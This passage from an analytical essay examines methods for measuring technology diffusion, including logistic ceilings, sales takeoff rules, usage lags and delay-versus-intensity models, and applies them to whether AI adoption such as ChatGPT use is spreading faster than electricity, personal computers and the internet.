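From early data, researchers can estimate the growth rate k and the product L e^(−kt₀), but not the ceiling L and the midpoint t₀ separately. This product is about 1.6% for both technologies. A high ceiling with a late midpoint fits the early data as well as a low ceiling with an early midpoint, and researchers can tell them apart only once growth slows.

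Forecasters who estimate the ceiling anyway tend to err in the same direction. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) examines the Bass model, which marketing researchers often use to forecast sales. The model has three parameters: the eventual number of adopters, m; a coefficient of innovation, p; and a coefficient of imitation, q. The chance that a future adopter adopts in a given period is p plus q times the fraction of eventual adopters who already have. If p is zero, the curve is logistic, with k equal to q.

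They re-estimated the model for 12 innovations as more data came in. On average, each 10% increase in the number of adopters so far raised the estimate of m by about 5% and lowered the estimate of q by about 10%. The estimate of m, the ceiling, was often close to the latest observed number of adopters, which implied that the technology had nearly finished spreading no matter when the estimate was made.

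The same drift appeared in artificial data that Van den Bulte and Lilien generated from the Bass model, so a wrong model can't be the only cause. In realistic conditions, the estimate of m could be 20% too low and the estimate of q 30% too high. A technology that will eventually reach half the population might be forecast to reach only 40%. If p is small, the estimated 10–90 time would also be almost a quarter too short. More flexible models did not solve the problem, and in tests on six innovations they made the drift larger.

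Forecasters also cannot apply a fixed correction. Bemmaor and Lee (2002, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*) found that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction, depending on how skewed the true curve is.

Ceilings can also move. Griliches expected better hybrids or a better market for corn to raise them. In 1957 he estimated ceilings of 53% for Louisiana and 60% for Mississippi, and by 1960 he thought hybrids would reach 70 to 80% of corn acreage in the South. The later figure is for the whole region, so it doesn't prove the state estimates wrong, but a low estimate was most likely in the South, where the switch was least complete. AI products improve much faster than seed corn did, so a ceiling that seems right for this year's products may be too low for next year's.

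### Dating a takeoff in sales

Marketing researchers can date the start of rapid growth without knowing how many people will eventually adopt a product. Sales of a new household product often stay low for years and then jump. Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, call this jump the takeoff and find that sales rise by more than 400% on average when it happens. Personal computers, for example, went on sale in 1974 but did not take off until 1982, when sales rose by 291% to more than three million, according to Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007).

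Golder and Tellis define takeoff as the first year in which a product's sales growth crosses a threshold, which is lower for products that already sell more units. Using the same threshold for every product would be a poor test. A product that sells 1,000 units one year and 4,000 the next has grown by 300%, but one large retailer might account for the whole increase. The same percentage growth from a base of a million units would clearly be a takeoff.

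The rule correctly identified the takeoff in over 90% of their product categories, but they developed it while studying those categories, so it might do less well on others. For the 16 categories introduced after the Second World War, takeoff came six years after launch on average, when 1.7% of potential buyers owned the product and its price had fallen to 63% of the original. Categories introduced before the war took an average of 18 years.

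Golder and Tellis also built a model to predict takeoff from price, market penetration and year of introduction. Its average error was 1.9 years for predictions made at launch and 1.2 years for predictions made a year ahead. A manufacturer planning a factory can tolerate an error of that size, but an entire AI takeoff could be shorter than that.

In 2003, Gerard Tellis, Stefan Stremersch and Eden Yin extended this work to 137 product launches in Europe. The time to takeoff varied greatly between countries, and cultural differences explained this variation better than economic differences did.

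Researchers disagree about what triggers a takeoff. Golder and Tellis found a strong link with falling prices. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) argues instead that early versions of a product are too primitive to sell widely, and that sales take off once new firms enter the market and quality improves. Low prices alone may not be enough. Personal computer prices fell by about 20% a year between 1974 and 1982, which implies they had dropped to roughly a sixth of their original level by the time sales took off.

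Energy researchers call the slow early period the formative phase, and they mark its end differently. The phase begins with regular commercial production and ends when 2.5% of potential users have adopted the technology. In between, firms test and refine the technology in small markets. The phase lasts 22 years on average for energy technologies, but some cases were much shorter. Grubler and colleagues note that it was relatively short for nuclear power plants, jet aircraft and fluid catalytic cracking, a method of refining oil. All three emerged around the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and firms shared their intellectual property.

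The 2.5% threshold follows a convention for the size of the first group of adopters. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) instead uses a market share of 1% for early adoption in *Diffusion of clean technologies*. On a logistic curve with the median HATCH speed, adoption takes almost six years to rise from 1% to 2.5% of the ceiling, so the two thresholds can give very different dates.

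Unlike Golder and Tellis's rule, the 2.5% mark requires an estimate of the ceiling if "potential users" means everyone who will eventually adopt. At year 0, 1.6% of people use each of the two invented technologies above. That is 4% of A's eventual users, so A's formative phase is over, but only 1.6% of B's, so B's formative phase has more than half a year left. Nobody at year 0 could know whether either technology's formative phase had ended.

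### Applying a takeoff rule to AI

A takeoff in sales is a much smaller event than an AI takeoff, since it happens when perhaps one household in 60 owns a product. A rule like Golder and Tellis's could at best date the start of AI's rapid spread, and only with some changes.

Researchers would first need an equivalent of a sale. A household that buys a refrigerator appears in the sales figures once and then not again for years. Someone who uses a chatbot may pay every month or not at all, and may use three chatbots at once. AI companies often publish their number of weekly users, but this counts everyone currently using the product, and the rule was designed for new sales in each period. The number of people who use any chatbot for the first time in a given month would be closer to a sales figure, but no single company can count it.

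They would also have to define the product category. Chatbots based on large language models became widely available in late 2022, but software that uses machine learning is decades older. The large existing sales in a broad category can hide a jump in one new product, while a narrow category makes every successful launch look like a takeoff.

A more basic problem is that the rule requires a jump after a period of low sales, and some AI products have hardly had such a period. WIPO's *How Do Technologies Diffuse?* (2026) says ChatGPT spread worldwide within days of its launch. Yearly data can't give a growth rate for its first year, because percentage growth from zero is undefined. Monthly data would solve this problem but would require a new threshold. A fivefold increase over a year, about the average at takeoff in Golder and Tellis's study, is only 14% a month if spread evenly, and students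 returning from their summer holidays might produce a monthly rise of that size.

A free app can gain users far more easily than a washing machine can gain buyers, so the old relationship between base and growth is unlikely to hold for digital products. To set the new threshold, researchers would need the histories of many such products, including ones that attracted millions of users and then lost them. Without those failures, they could not estimate how often the rule would give a false alarm.

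No such collection of cases exists for AI takeoff as a whole, because it can happen only once. Christiano's test avoids this problem by fixing the required growth in advance, at a doubling of world output. A fixed rate is reasonable because world output is so large that a doubling could not be a fluke of small numbers. AI revenue and the share of tasks that AI performs both started close to zero, so early growth of several hundred per cent in either would have meant little. Anyone who wants to use them as an alarm should decide beforehand how much growth would count at each level of revenue or task share, since it is easy to choose a threshold that gives the year that seems right once the data are in.

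## How can intensity of use and delay be measured?

An adopter share counts a firm with one user the same as a firm with a thousand, so use could grow a thousandfold without changing the share.

How intensively a technology is used can matter more than whether it has been adopted. Comin and Mestieri cite a study by Gregory Clark of cotton mills around 1910, in which most of the differences in productivity between countries came from how intensively the mills used their spindles and looms. Recording only which countries had the machines would not have captured these differences in use.

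### Counting use instead of users

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn assembled the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset, which mostly measures how much a country uses a technology. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes records of 104 technologies in 161 countries over about 200 years, ending in 2003. Some records count machines, such as tractors. Others count output, such as tonnes of steel from a particular kind of furnace, or users, such as households with cable television. Researchers divide these totals by a country's population or economic output.

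National totals are much easier to find than adopter shares, which require surveys of individual firms or farms. They also don't require researchers to decide who the potential adopters are. But use per person doesn't show whether many people use a technology a little or a few people use it a lot.

Use per person often doesn't follow the logistic curve that fits adopter shares well. This was the first finding of *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006), which used an early version of CHAT with 5,678 pairs of a technology and a country. In 1,291 of these, the data covered only the late stages of diffusion and were too straight to fit a curve to. In another 466, use was falling because something better had replaced the technology, as with sailing ships. The logistic curve failed in 2,084 of the remaining 3,921 pairs, or 53%.

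| Kind of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The ceiling keeps rising | 1,098 |
| Use falls, although nothing better has replaced the technology | 454 |
| The fitted curve starts implausibly late | 336 |
| The fitted curve starts before the technology's invention | 202 |

(The published counts add up to 2,090, six more than the published total.)

Some of these failures aren't evidence about how technologies spread. In Tanzania, for example, the number of cars per person fell because the population grew faster than the number of cars. The rising ceilings are more informative. They appeared for cars, personal computers, cash machines and card terminals, among others. The share of adopters can't go above 100%, but the number of cars per person can keep rising as households that already have a car buy a second.

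AI probably belongs in this group. A person can become a chatbot user only once but can run any number of AI agents at the same time. A forecast that assumes a fixed ceiling could therefore be reasonable for the number of AI users but badly wrong for the amount of AI use.

### Usage lags

*World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) converts differences in technology use into years, because quantities such as tonnes of steel and kilometres of air travel are hard to compare. A country's usage lag is the number of years since the leading country, which the paper takes to be the United States, last had that country's current level of use. In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so its lag was 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

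The calculation needs a long historical record only for the leader, the United States. For any other country, a single figure is enough. If that figure falls between two American figures, the researchers draw a straight line between those two and read off the date when the United States reached the same level.

Many of the lags were very long. In 1990, 70 of the 112 countries with data had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, the year Henry Ford sold his first Model T. In 1970, countries more than 50 years behind in electricity did not produce enough to keep one 60-watt bulb lit for each person.

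A usage lag doesn't predict how long a country will take to catch up. For example, Comin and colleagues also calculated lags for income per person, and Ireland's fell from 56 years in 1950 to 13 in 2000. Lags for new technologies also tend to look small, because a lag can't be longer than the technology has existed.

The method fails when the country chosen as the leader isn't ahead. In 2002, 32 of 145 countries had more mobile phones per person than the United States, the chosen leader, but the method gave them a lag of zero instead of a lead.

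This measure also can't distinguish a late start from light use. Spaniards might have begun buying computers 13 years after Americans, or begun at almost the same time and bought fewer. To tell these apart, researchers need each country's whole history of use and a model of what that history should look like.

### Separating delay from intensity

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) proposed such a model, and Comin later extended it with Martí Mestieri. The model treats a technology as a stream of versions, each a little better than the last. A country with an adoption lag of D years starts to use the technology D years after its invention. From then on, the best version in use there is always D years old.

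Each version a country adds makes the technology more productive, but by less than the one before. Going from one kind of tractor to two makes more difference than going from 50 to 51. Use therefore grows quickly at first and then more slowly. In simplified form, the equation is:

ln(use at time t) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

The year of invention is τ, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived in the country. The last term makes the curve steep at first and then flatter. The middle term is a steady trend, mainly due to improvement in the technology itself. The model assumes b and c are the same in every country, while a (which reflects intensity) and D (the delay) can differ.

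If D is ten years longer, the country reaches each point on the curved part ten years later, so the curve shifts sideways. If a is lower, the logarithm of use is lower by the same amount at every date, so use is lower by the same percentage and the curve shifts straight down. Taxes on machinery, a shortage of roads for trucks or a lack of credit could all have this effect.

The full equation also adjusts for national income and wages, because richer countries buy more of almost everything. A low estimate of intensity therefore reflects more than low income.

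Researchers can measure the delay only from the early, curved part of the record. Suppose b is zero and c is one, so use is proportional to the number of years since the technology arrived. Country A starts ten years after the leader but then uses the technology just as intensively. Country B starts when the leader does but always uses 75% as much.

| Years since the leader started | Use in the leading country | Use in A | Use in B |
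|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 80 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 75 |

In year 40, A and B have the same level of use and therefore the same usage lag, but for different reasons. The difference is obvious in early growth. Between years 12 and 20, use grows fivefold in A but only by 67% in B. Between years 80 and 100, it grows by 29% in A and 25% in B, a gap that ordinary data errors could hide. A researcher with only the late figures might conclude that A had started on time and used the technology a little less than the leader.

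Comin and Mestieri first estimate b and c for each technology from the records of the United States, the United Kingdom and France, which are the longest. They then apply these values to every other country and find the a and D that best fit its data. According to Brookings' *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* (2014), this lets researchers estimate a country's long-run level of use before the technology has finished spreading there.

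This approach seems to avoid the problem that early data cannot show where the ceiling is, but only because it takes the shape of the curve from countries that are further along. If the shape differs between countries, the estimates will be wrong. Comin and Hobijn checked this by letting each country have its own value of c, and in 69% of cases they could not rule out that it was the same as the common value. A similar check in a later version of the model gave 94%. These results are reassuring, though noisy data make it hard to rule out a common value even if the true values differ.

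### Estimates for older technologies

Comin and Mestieri applied the model to 25 technologies and found an average adoption lag of 44 years. The average country used a technology at 54% of the intensity of Western countries. The table shows six of the technologies, with intensities calculated from the published logarithms.

| Technology | Average adoption lag | Average intensity, relative to Western countries |
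|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 121 years | 99% |
| Electricity | 48 years | 56% |
| Cars | 39 years | 32% |
| Personal computers | 16 years | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 13 years | 47% |
| Internet | 7 years | 38% |

The internet reached countries sooner than any of the other technologies, but the average country used it much less than Western countries did. Ships arrived extremely late, but the average country ended up using them about as much as Western countries did.

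*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found that adoption lags in poor and rich countries had converged over two centuries, while the gap in intensity of use had widened. In the paper's model, these two changes account for 75% of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. The lags mattered more in the nineteenth century and intensity in the twentieth. Tracking only the arrival of new technologies would have suggested that poor countries were catching up.

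An estimated lag can differ from the one implied by the historical date of first use. Comin and Hobijn estimate that Japan adopted steam and motor ships in 1901, but Japanese companies were already running steamships in the 1870s. The estimate is the starting date that best fits the growth of Japan's merchant fleet over the whole period. Comin and Hobijn also assume that a country's lag never changes. If it does, the estimate will mostly reflect the lag when the technology first arrived, because that is when the curve bends most.

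Only 67% of the estimates in the study of 25 technologies were usable. The researchers rejected an estimate if it was too imprecise or if it implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. Comin and Hobijn give three common reasons for implausible results:

- the data are too noisy to show the curve;
- the data start long after the technology arrived;
- use speeds up over time when the model expects it to slow down, as in some African countries that went through decolonisation or civil war.

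Dropping these cases could bias the averages. If countries with disrupted histories also adopted technologies later, the true average lag is longer than 44 years.

Economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization have since extended the estimates to newer technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) covers 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag is 41 years, and developing economies use technologies at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones. Only 57% of the estimates were usable.

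Fink and colleagues' data for 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks count the people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The average lag for 4G was just two years, and developing economies appeared to use it at 135% of the level in advanced economies. Fink and colleagues interpret this as leapfrogging, in which countries skip landlines and go straight to mobile networks. The three mobile networks are the only technologies in the study invented after 1990, so the study's evidence that gaps in intensity have begun to close for the newest technologies comes from data on coverage.

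The estimates also depend on which invention date is chosen. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype from 1973, which gives an average lag of 37 years. Counting from the first electric cars in the nineteenth century would add at least 70 years. Measuring a lag for AI would raise the same problem, since the count could start with the first neural networks, the first large language models or the launch of ChatGPT.

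### New AI models and light use

For AI, the adoption lag would be the age of the best model in use. It is very short for software developers who pay to connect their programs to a model over the internet. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025) used data from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to models from many companies. It found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter moved to the newest one within two months of its release.

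Switching is easy because developers can often plug a new model into software they already have. Epoch AI compares the speed to that of iPhone updates, where half of eligible phones moved to the next version of Apple's operating system in about five weeks. The switch was less complete for Google's models. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash lost more than half of its share within about a month of the first Gemini 2.5 release but was still the most widely used. OpenRouter's customers may also switch faster than most, since the service exists to make switching easy.

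Two months is longer than the lag as Comin and Hobijn's model defines it, which depends only on the best version that anyone in the country uses. If a single firm starts using an AI model on the day it comes out, the lag is zero. The two months measure how long the remaining users took to follow. This difference hardly matters for a technology with lags of several decades, but it makes up most of the measured lag for AI.

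Most people who used ChatGPT in 2025 were further from the frontier. About 95% had no paid subscription in April of that year, according to Epoch AI, and they mainly used weaker models or had strict limits on how often they could use the best ones.

Sina's *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI removed the limit on free text chats, made GPT-5.6 Luna the default model for free users and gave them a button for deeper reasoning. Someone who doesn't pay may now be using a fairly recent model, so the share of users who pay is a weaker indicator of version lags than it was in 2025.

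More people are also paying for ChatGPT. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports over 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026, about one in twelve weekly users. That total includes business plans, which OpenAI's February figure of 50 million left out. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports more than nine million paying business users in February. Counting both subscribers and business users, the paying share rose from between 6% and 7% in February to about 8% in December.

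The age of a model can also be misleading. Newer tractors are usually better, but AI companies often release small, cheap models alongside their most capable ones, so a small model released last month may be less capable than a large one from last year. A better measure of version lag would be how long ago the best available model was only as capable as the one a person uses now. Companies may also use their strongest models internally before release, and counting from the start of internal use would make everyone else's lag longer.

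A country can have a short adoption lag and still use AI with low intensity. Suppose that every office worker in a country gets the newest model on the day it comes out but uses it only to edit one email a week. The adoption lag is zero and the adopter share is 100%, yet AI does almost none of the country's work. In another country, firms might use a year-old model all day to handle half of their paperwork. AI has a much larger economic effect in the second country, despite the longer lag.

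Intensity is harder to measure than delay. OpenAI reported that the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) it processed grew 50-fold between November 2023 and October 2024. The number of ChatGPT users grew about 2.5- to 3-fold over the same period, so Epoch AI estimates that tokens per user may have grown as much as 20-fold. Some of this growth could have come from longer answers. Survey results on how often people use AI are mixed. The Pew Research Center found little change between 2022 and 2024 in how often people said they interacted with AI, while Gallup found that the share who used it at least a few times a week rose from 11% in 2023 to 19% in 2025.

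### Can researchers compute usage lags for AI?

Researchers could probably compute rough usage lags between countries for a single AI product, but not yet for AI as a whole. They would need a long record of use per person in the leading country and at least one comparable figure for each other country. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) draws on data on how often people use ChatGPT over time and how its use has grown in different regions. These data cover only individual plans, so they leave out business plans and all competing products. A country whose people mostly use another company's chatbot would appear far behind even though it might not be.

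The United States would not necessarily be the right country to measure other countries' lags against. It was behind many countries in mobile phones, and researchers would have to check which country was ahead in AI in each period. They would also need to measure the lags in months. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so no country can be much more than four years behind in its use, and yearly figures would put most countries in one of four or five groups.

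Separating delay from intensity would be even harder, because the Comin–Hobijn model takes the shape of its curve from countries with long records, and no country has a long record for modern AI. With only a few years of data, researchers could not tell whether a country with low use had started late or would always use AI less.

A usage lag of a given length can also correspond to a much larger gap in use for AI than for older technologies. Suppose that people in one country now send as many chatbot messages as people in the leading country did 15 months ago. If use in the leading country grows by 2% a year, people there now send about 2.5% more messages. If use doubles every six months, they send more than five times as many. During a fast takeoff, a country could therefore be only months behind and still use far less AI than the leader.

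The service itself has also changed. A kilowatt-hour could do the same work in Uruguay in 1990 as in the United States in 1949, but a chatbot message sent today usually goes to a much more capable model than one sent 15 months ago. A country with a usage lag of 15 months may send as many messages as the leader did 15 months ago but get far more work done with them.

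## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies, and how far does the answer depend on the method?

Most comparisons of AI with earlier technologies are based on how many years each took to reach a given share of people. Epoch AI used this method in 2025 and concluded that AI had very plausibly spread faster than almost any technology in history.

### AI against the trend in household technologies

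Epoch AI began with a chart by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig that shows the share of American households with electricity, telephones, microwaves and other consumer goods in each year. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of households and the telephone about six, while later products took less time. A line fitted to the data puts the time to 70% at around 40 years in 1900 and 17 years in 2000. Epoch AI extended lines like this one to 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

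| Share reached | Years predicted by the trend | Years taken by weekly ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | Just under 2 |
| 30% | 10.5 | About 2.5 |
| 50% | 12 | No figure |
| 70% | 13 | No figure |

Epoch AI estimated how many Americans were using ChatGPT from the number of users worldwide and the share of visits to ChatGPT's website that came from the United States. The 30% figure may be too high, because Epoch AI also reports 500 million users worldwide in April 2025 and a 15.7% American share of visits, which together imply that about 23% of Americans were using ChatGPT. Both figures are far ahead of the trend.

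Generative AI as a whole has since passed 50% too. It reached 62% of Americans in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* This measure is looser because it covers every generative AI tool and isn't limited to weekly users.

In these data, the time technologies took to reach 10% stayed flat or rose slightly over the century, and only the times to higher shares fell. The prediction of eight years to 10% therefore doesn't assume that technologies have been spreading faster, and at 10% Epoch AI is in effect comparing ChatGPT with the historical average.

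### When to start the clock

Epoch AI timed AI's spread from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It found that starting from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would add about two years but would not change its conclusion.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* counts the years of AI adoption from February 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. It treats GPT-2 as the first usable product, equivalent to the first mass-market personal computers in 1977 and the opening of the commercial internet in 1995. By the second quarter of 2026, seven years after GPT-2, 45% of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs. The internet reached 42% after about six years, while the personal computer took 16 years to reach 46%.

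The paper also gives dates for a breakthrough and a mass standard for both AI and the personal computer, so the comparison can start at any of three points. It uses AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that started the current wave of research, as the breakthrough for AI.

| Starting point | AI, to 45% of workers | Personal computer, to 46% of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 13.5 years (AlexNet, 2012) | 22 years (microprocessor, 1971) |
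| First usable product | 7 years (GPT-2, 2019) | 16 years (Apple II and its rivals, 1977) |
| Mass standard | 3.5 years (ChatGPT, 2022) | 12 years (IBM PC, 1981) |

AI has spread much faster than the personal computer whether timing starts at AlexNet, GPT-2 or ChatGPT, but whether it has spread faster than the internet depends on the starting point. The internet took about six years from its commercial opening. AI took a little over half as long from ChatGPT, about a year longer than the internet from GPT-2, and more than twice as long as the internet from AlexNet.

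AlexNet is a poor match for 1995, because office workers had no way to use it. A comparison that starts at AI's breakthrough should also start at the internet's. If the internet's breakthrough was the first link of the ARPANET research network in 1969, the internet took 32 years. GPT-2 is a better match but still a doubtful one, because its text soon drifted off topic and OpenAI at first released only a small version, so very few people could have used it for their jobs. ChatGPT is closer to what the public got in 1995, which suggests that AI really has reached workers faster than the internet did.

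Epoch AI's result also holds for most choices of starting point. The share of Americans using ChatGPT weekly reached 10% about five and a half years after GPT-2, sooner than the eight years the trend predicts. AI is slower than the trend only when measured from AlexNet, which gives about 12 years.

### Where to start and stop measuring

A similar problem underlies energy researchers' dispute over rapid transitions. *The history and politics of energy transitions* (Sovacool, 2016) lists ten rapid transitions, including efficient lighting in Swedish offices, improved cookstoves in China and nuclear power in France. They took between one and 16 years to go from 1% to 25% of their markets. The geographer Vaclav Smil, on the other side of the dispute, found that coal took 103 years to reach 5% of American energy use and another 26 to reach 25%.

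Sovacool's times stopped at 25% rather than 50%, so Grubler and colleagues doubled them to correct for this. They left out Brazil's flex-fuel cars and Kuwait's switch to oil, which they considered not comparable. After doubling, the other eight cases took six to 32 years, compared with 47 to 69 years for the energy transitions of western European economies in the twentieth century.

On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the time between two shares is proportional to the change in ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share, so doubling is the wrong correction for these cases.

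| Start | Change up to 25% | Change up to 50% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.20 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 3.50 | 4.60 | 1.3 |

Stopping at 25% halves the time only if measurement starts at 10%. Sovacool started at 1%, so the correction should be about 1.3-fold, and the eight cases would have taken about four to 21 years. Even this correction may be too large for American air conditioning, because Sovacool starts timing it in 1947, when manufacturers sold only 43,000 units, enough for far fewer than 1% of homes.

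The choice of starting point can affect the measured diffusion time more than the choice of endpoint. By Smil's count, American oil took about 80 years to reach a 25% share, but it rose from 2.4% to 24% in the 25 years from 1900 to 1925. Starting at 1% or 2% therefore leaves out much of the slow formative phase. Grubler and colleagues also make this criticism, which is stronger than their point about the factor of two.

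ChatGPT had almost no slow start of its own, partly because researchers had already spent years developing language models that few people used. Measuring from its launch leaves out most of that work. This is reasonable for measuring how fast a finished AI product can spread, but not how long a new idea takes to reach wide use.

Grubler and colleagues also objected that the flex-fuel case measured new car sales, a flow, rather than the cars on the road, a stock. As with catalytic converters, the cars on the road changed years after new cars did, because people keep their cars for a long time.

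Chatbots don't face this delay, since a new user has nothing to scrap. With office software, the stock may even change faster than use does. If a company adds an AI assistant to a program that millions of people already have, they all get it at once, although many may never open it. The slow-changing stocks that matter for AI are more likely to be firms' databases, contracts and working habits.

Sovacool concedes much of the argument about measurement. Brazil's flex-fuel transition took one year if timing starts with the government's programme, more than 20 if it starts with the first flex-fuel vehicle, and more than 80 if it starts with the first Brazilian engine that could run on ethanol. But Sovacool also argues that planners can learn from past transitions to speed up later ones. In *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, a reply to critics, Sovacool and Geels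 ask researchers to consider a transition's scale as well as its speed, and to study what happens when costs fall or technology improves rapidly.

### People, households, firms and hours

Epoch AI compares the share of people who use ChatGPT with the share of households that owned older technologies. This probably understates how much faster AI is spreading. If 10% of people use a chatbot and they are spread at random across two-person homes, 19% of homes have a user. Real users are more likely to live together than random spread implies, which would bring the figure closer to 10%, but counting homes instead of people could only make AI look faster.

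Comparisons of workplace use are less consistent. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* notes that 24% of American employers used AI by October 2026, close to the 25% of workers who used a computer in 1984. The two figures measure different things, since the first counts firms and the second counts workers.

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on the unit counted. Around the end of 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The San Francisco Fed's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* reports that in November about 41% of people used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI. The computer had reached 25% after seven years, so AI could be somewhat behind it (at 18%) or three times as far along (at 78%). The San Francisco Fed thinks most of the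 variation comes from differences in whom each survey samples and what it counts.

How fast electricity appears to have spread depends on whether researchers count homes or factory power. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* reports that electric motors supplied a tenth of American factory power in 1904, eight years after a transmission line from Niagara opened. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, cites a series that rises from 9% in 1909 to 53% in 1929. Its figures are lower, perhaps because they count only electricity that factories bought from utilities.

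The closest equivalent for AI is the share of work done with it. Narayanan's slides give an estimate of 0.5–3.5% of work hours when 40% of American adults used generative AI. A later figure from Nielsen, in *AI Use in the Real World*, is about 5.2% of American work hours.

By this measure, AI is not clearly spreading faster than even electricity did. Seven years after GPT-2, the share of work hours spent using AI is about half the share of factory power that electric motors supplied after eight years. Counting from ChatGPT instead would give AI more than four years to catch up before the eight-year mark. Hours of use may also understate what AI does, since someone can spend ten minutes instructing an AI agent that then works alone all afternoon.

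### Successes, old infrastructure and regional averages

Epoch AI's trend includes only technologies that eventually reached 70% of households. This leaves out the internet, probably the most useful comparison for AI, because it had not reached 70% when the data ended in 2005. A similar rule for factories would leave out industrial robots. Goldschlag reports that 12% of American manufacturing establishments used them in 2021, 60 years after the first installation. Ignoring slow or failed technologies makes past adoption look faster than it was, so this bias works against Epoch AI's conclusion.

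But people compare ChatGPT with electricity because it was a sensational success, so it is not a random choice either. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related criticism of a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, much sooner than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Instagram was of little use until people's friends had joined, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged a subscription. The social network Threads, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "something of a dud", initially grew at least as fast as ChatGPT.

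They add that ChatGPT took about another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, which suggests that growth in the first two months mostly reflected curiosity. It has since passed 1.2 billion weekly users, so the slowdown did not last. Still, 100 million people are only a little over 1% of the world's population, and reaching them quickly is weak evidence of how quickly the rest will adopt it.

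Energy research has the same bias towards successes. Grubler and colleagues point out that households in China and Indonesia switched cooking fuels quickly, but that India had no comparable transition despite many programmes to encourage one. A list of rapid transitions can show that they are possible, but not how common they are.

ChatGPT also had an advantage over electricity, because most of its users already had a phone or computer and an internet connection. Grubler and colleagues show how much existing infrastructure can matter by comparing how long transport technologies took to go from 10% to 90% diffusion in the United States and the Soviet Union.

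| Change | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives on existing railways | 12 years | 13 years |
| Improving existing track | 26 years | 27 years |
| Building the railway network | 54 years | 37 and 44 years, in two waves |
| Building all transport networks | 80 years | 80 years |

The two countries had very different economies but similar times, which suggests that the kind of change mattered more than who was in charge of it.

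Chatbots run on existing devices and networks, much as new locomotives can run on existing track. Social media also used existing devices and networks, so it is a fairer comparison than electricity or the telephone, which needed networks of their own. Goldschlag reports that the share of American adults using social media rose from 5% in 2005 to over 40% in 2010. Generative AI reached 62% less than five years after ChatGPT's launch, so it still looks faster, but the gap is much smaller than with electricity. Other uses of AI may be more like improving the track. For example, an insurer may need to reorganise its records before an AI agent can handle claims.

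Averaging over regions can make a technology seem to spread more slowly than it does in each one. Suppose a technology takes ten years to go from 10% to 90% in each of two countries of equal size, but starts 20 years later in the second. In the two countries combined, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 26 years. Grubler and colleagues add that technologies tend to spread more slowly in the countries that develop them, but usually end up more widely used there.

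Epoch AI avoids this problem by comparing technologies within the United States, but the result may not apply elsewhere. Nielsen reports that the share of hours workers spend using AI is roughly twice as high in the United States as in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, adoption rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States but by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. If that continues, AI will spread considerably more slowly worldwide than in the United States.

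### Comparing technologies at equal levels of use

Researchers can avoid choosing a launch date by comparing technologies at the same share of users. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (Watanabe, 2026) uses this method to measure how unequally AI has spread. Comparing technologies by years since launch would confuse inequality with speed, because a technology that almost everyone uses cannot have a large gap in use between groups.

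Watanabe matched each European country's rate of generative AI use in 2025 to the year when its rate of internet use was closest. In Spain, 37.9% of people used generative AI in 2025, and 36.6% used the internet in 2003. The gap in use between people with high and low levels of education was about 30 percentage points for AI and 56 points for the internet.

In the study, 16 of 35 countries could be matched to within five points. The education gap was smaller for AI than for the internet in 15 of them, with a median of 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 for the internet. The result is less secure when the gap is measured as a ratio. Many people in the low-education group are also students who have not finished school, and they may use AI a lot. When Watanabe allowed for changes in how educated each population was, the difference between the AI and internet gaps shrank to about 10 or 11 points, in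 only seven or eight countries.

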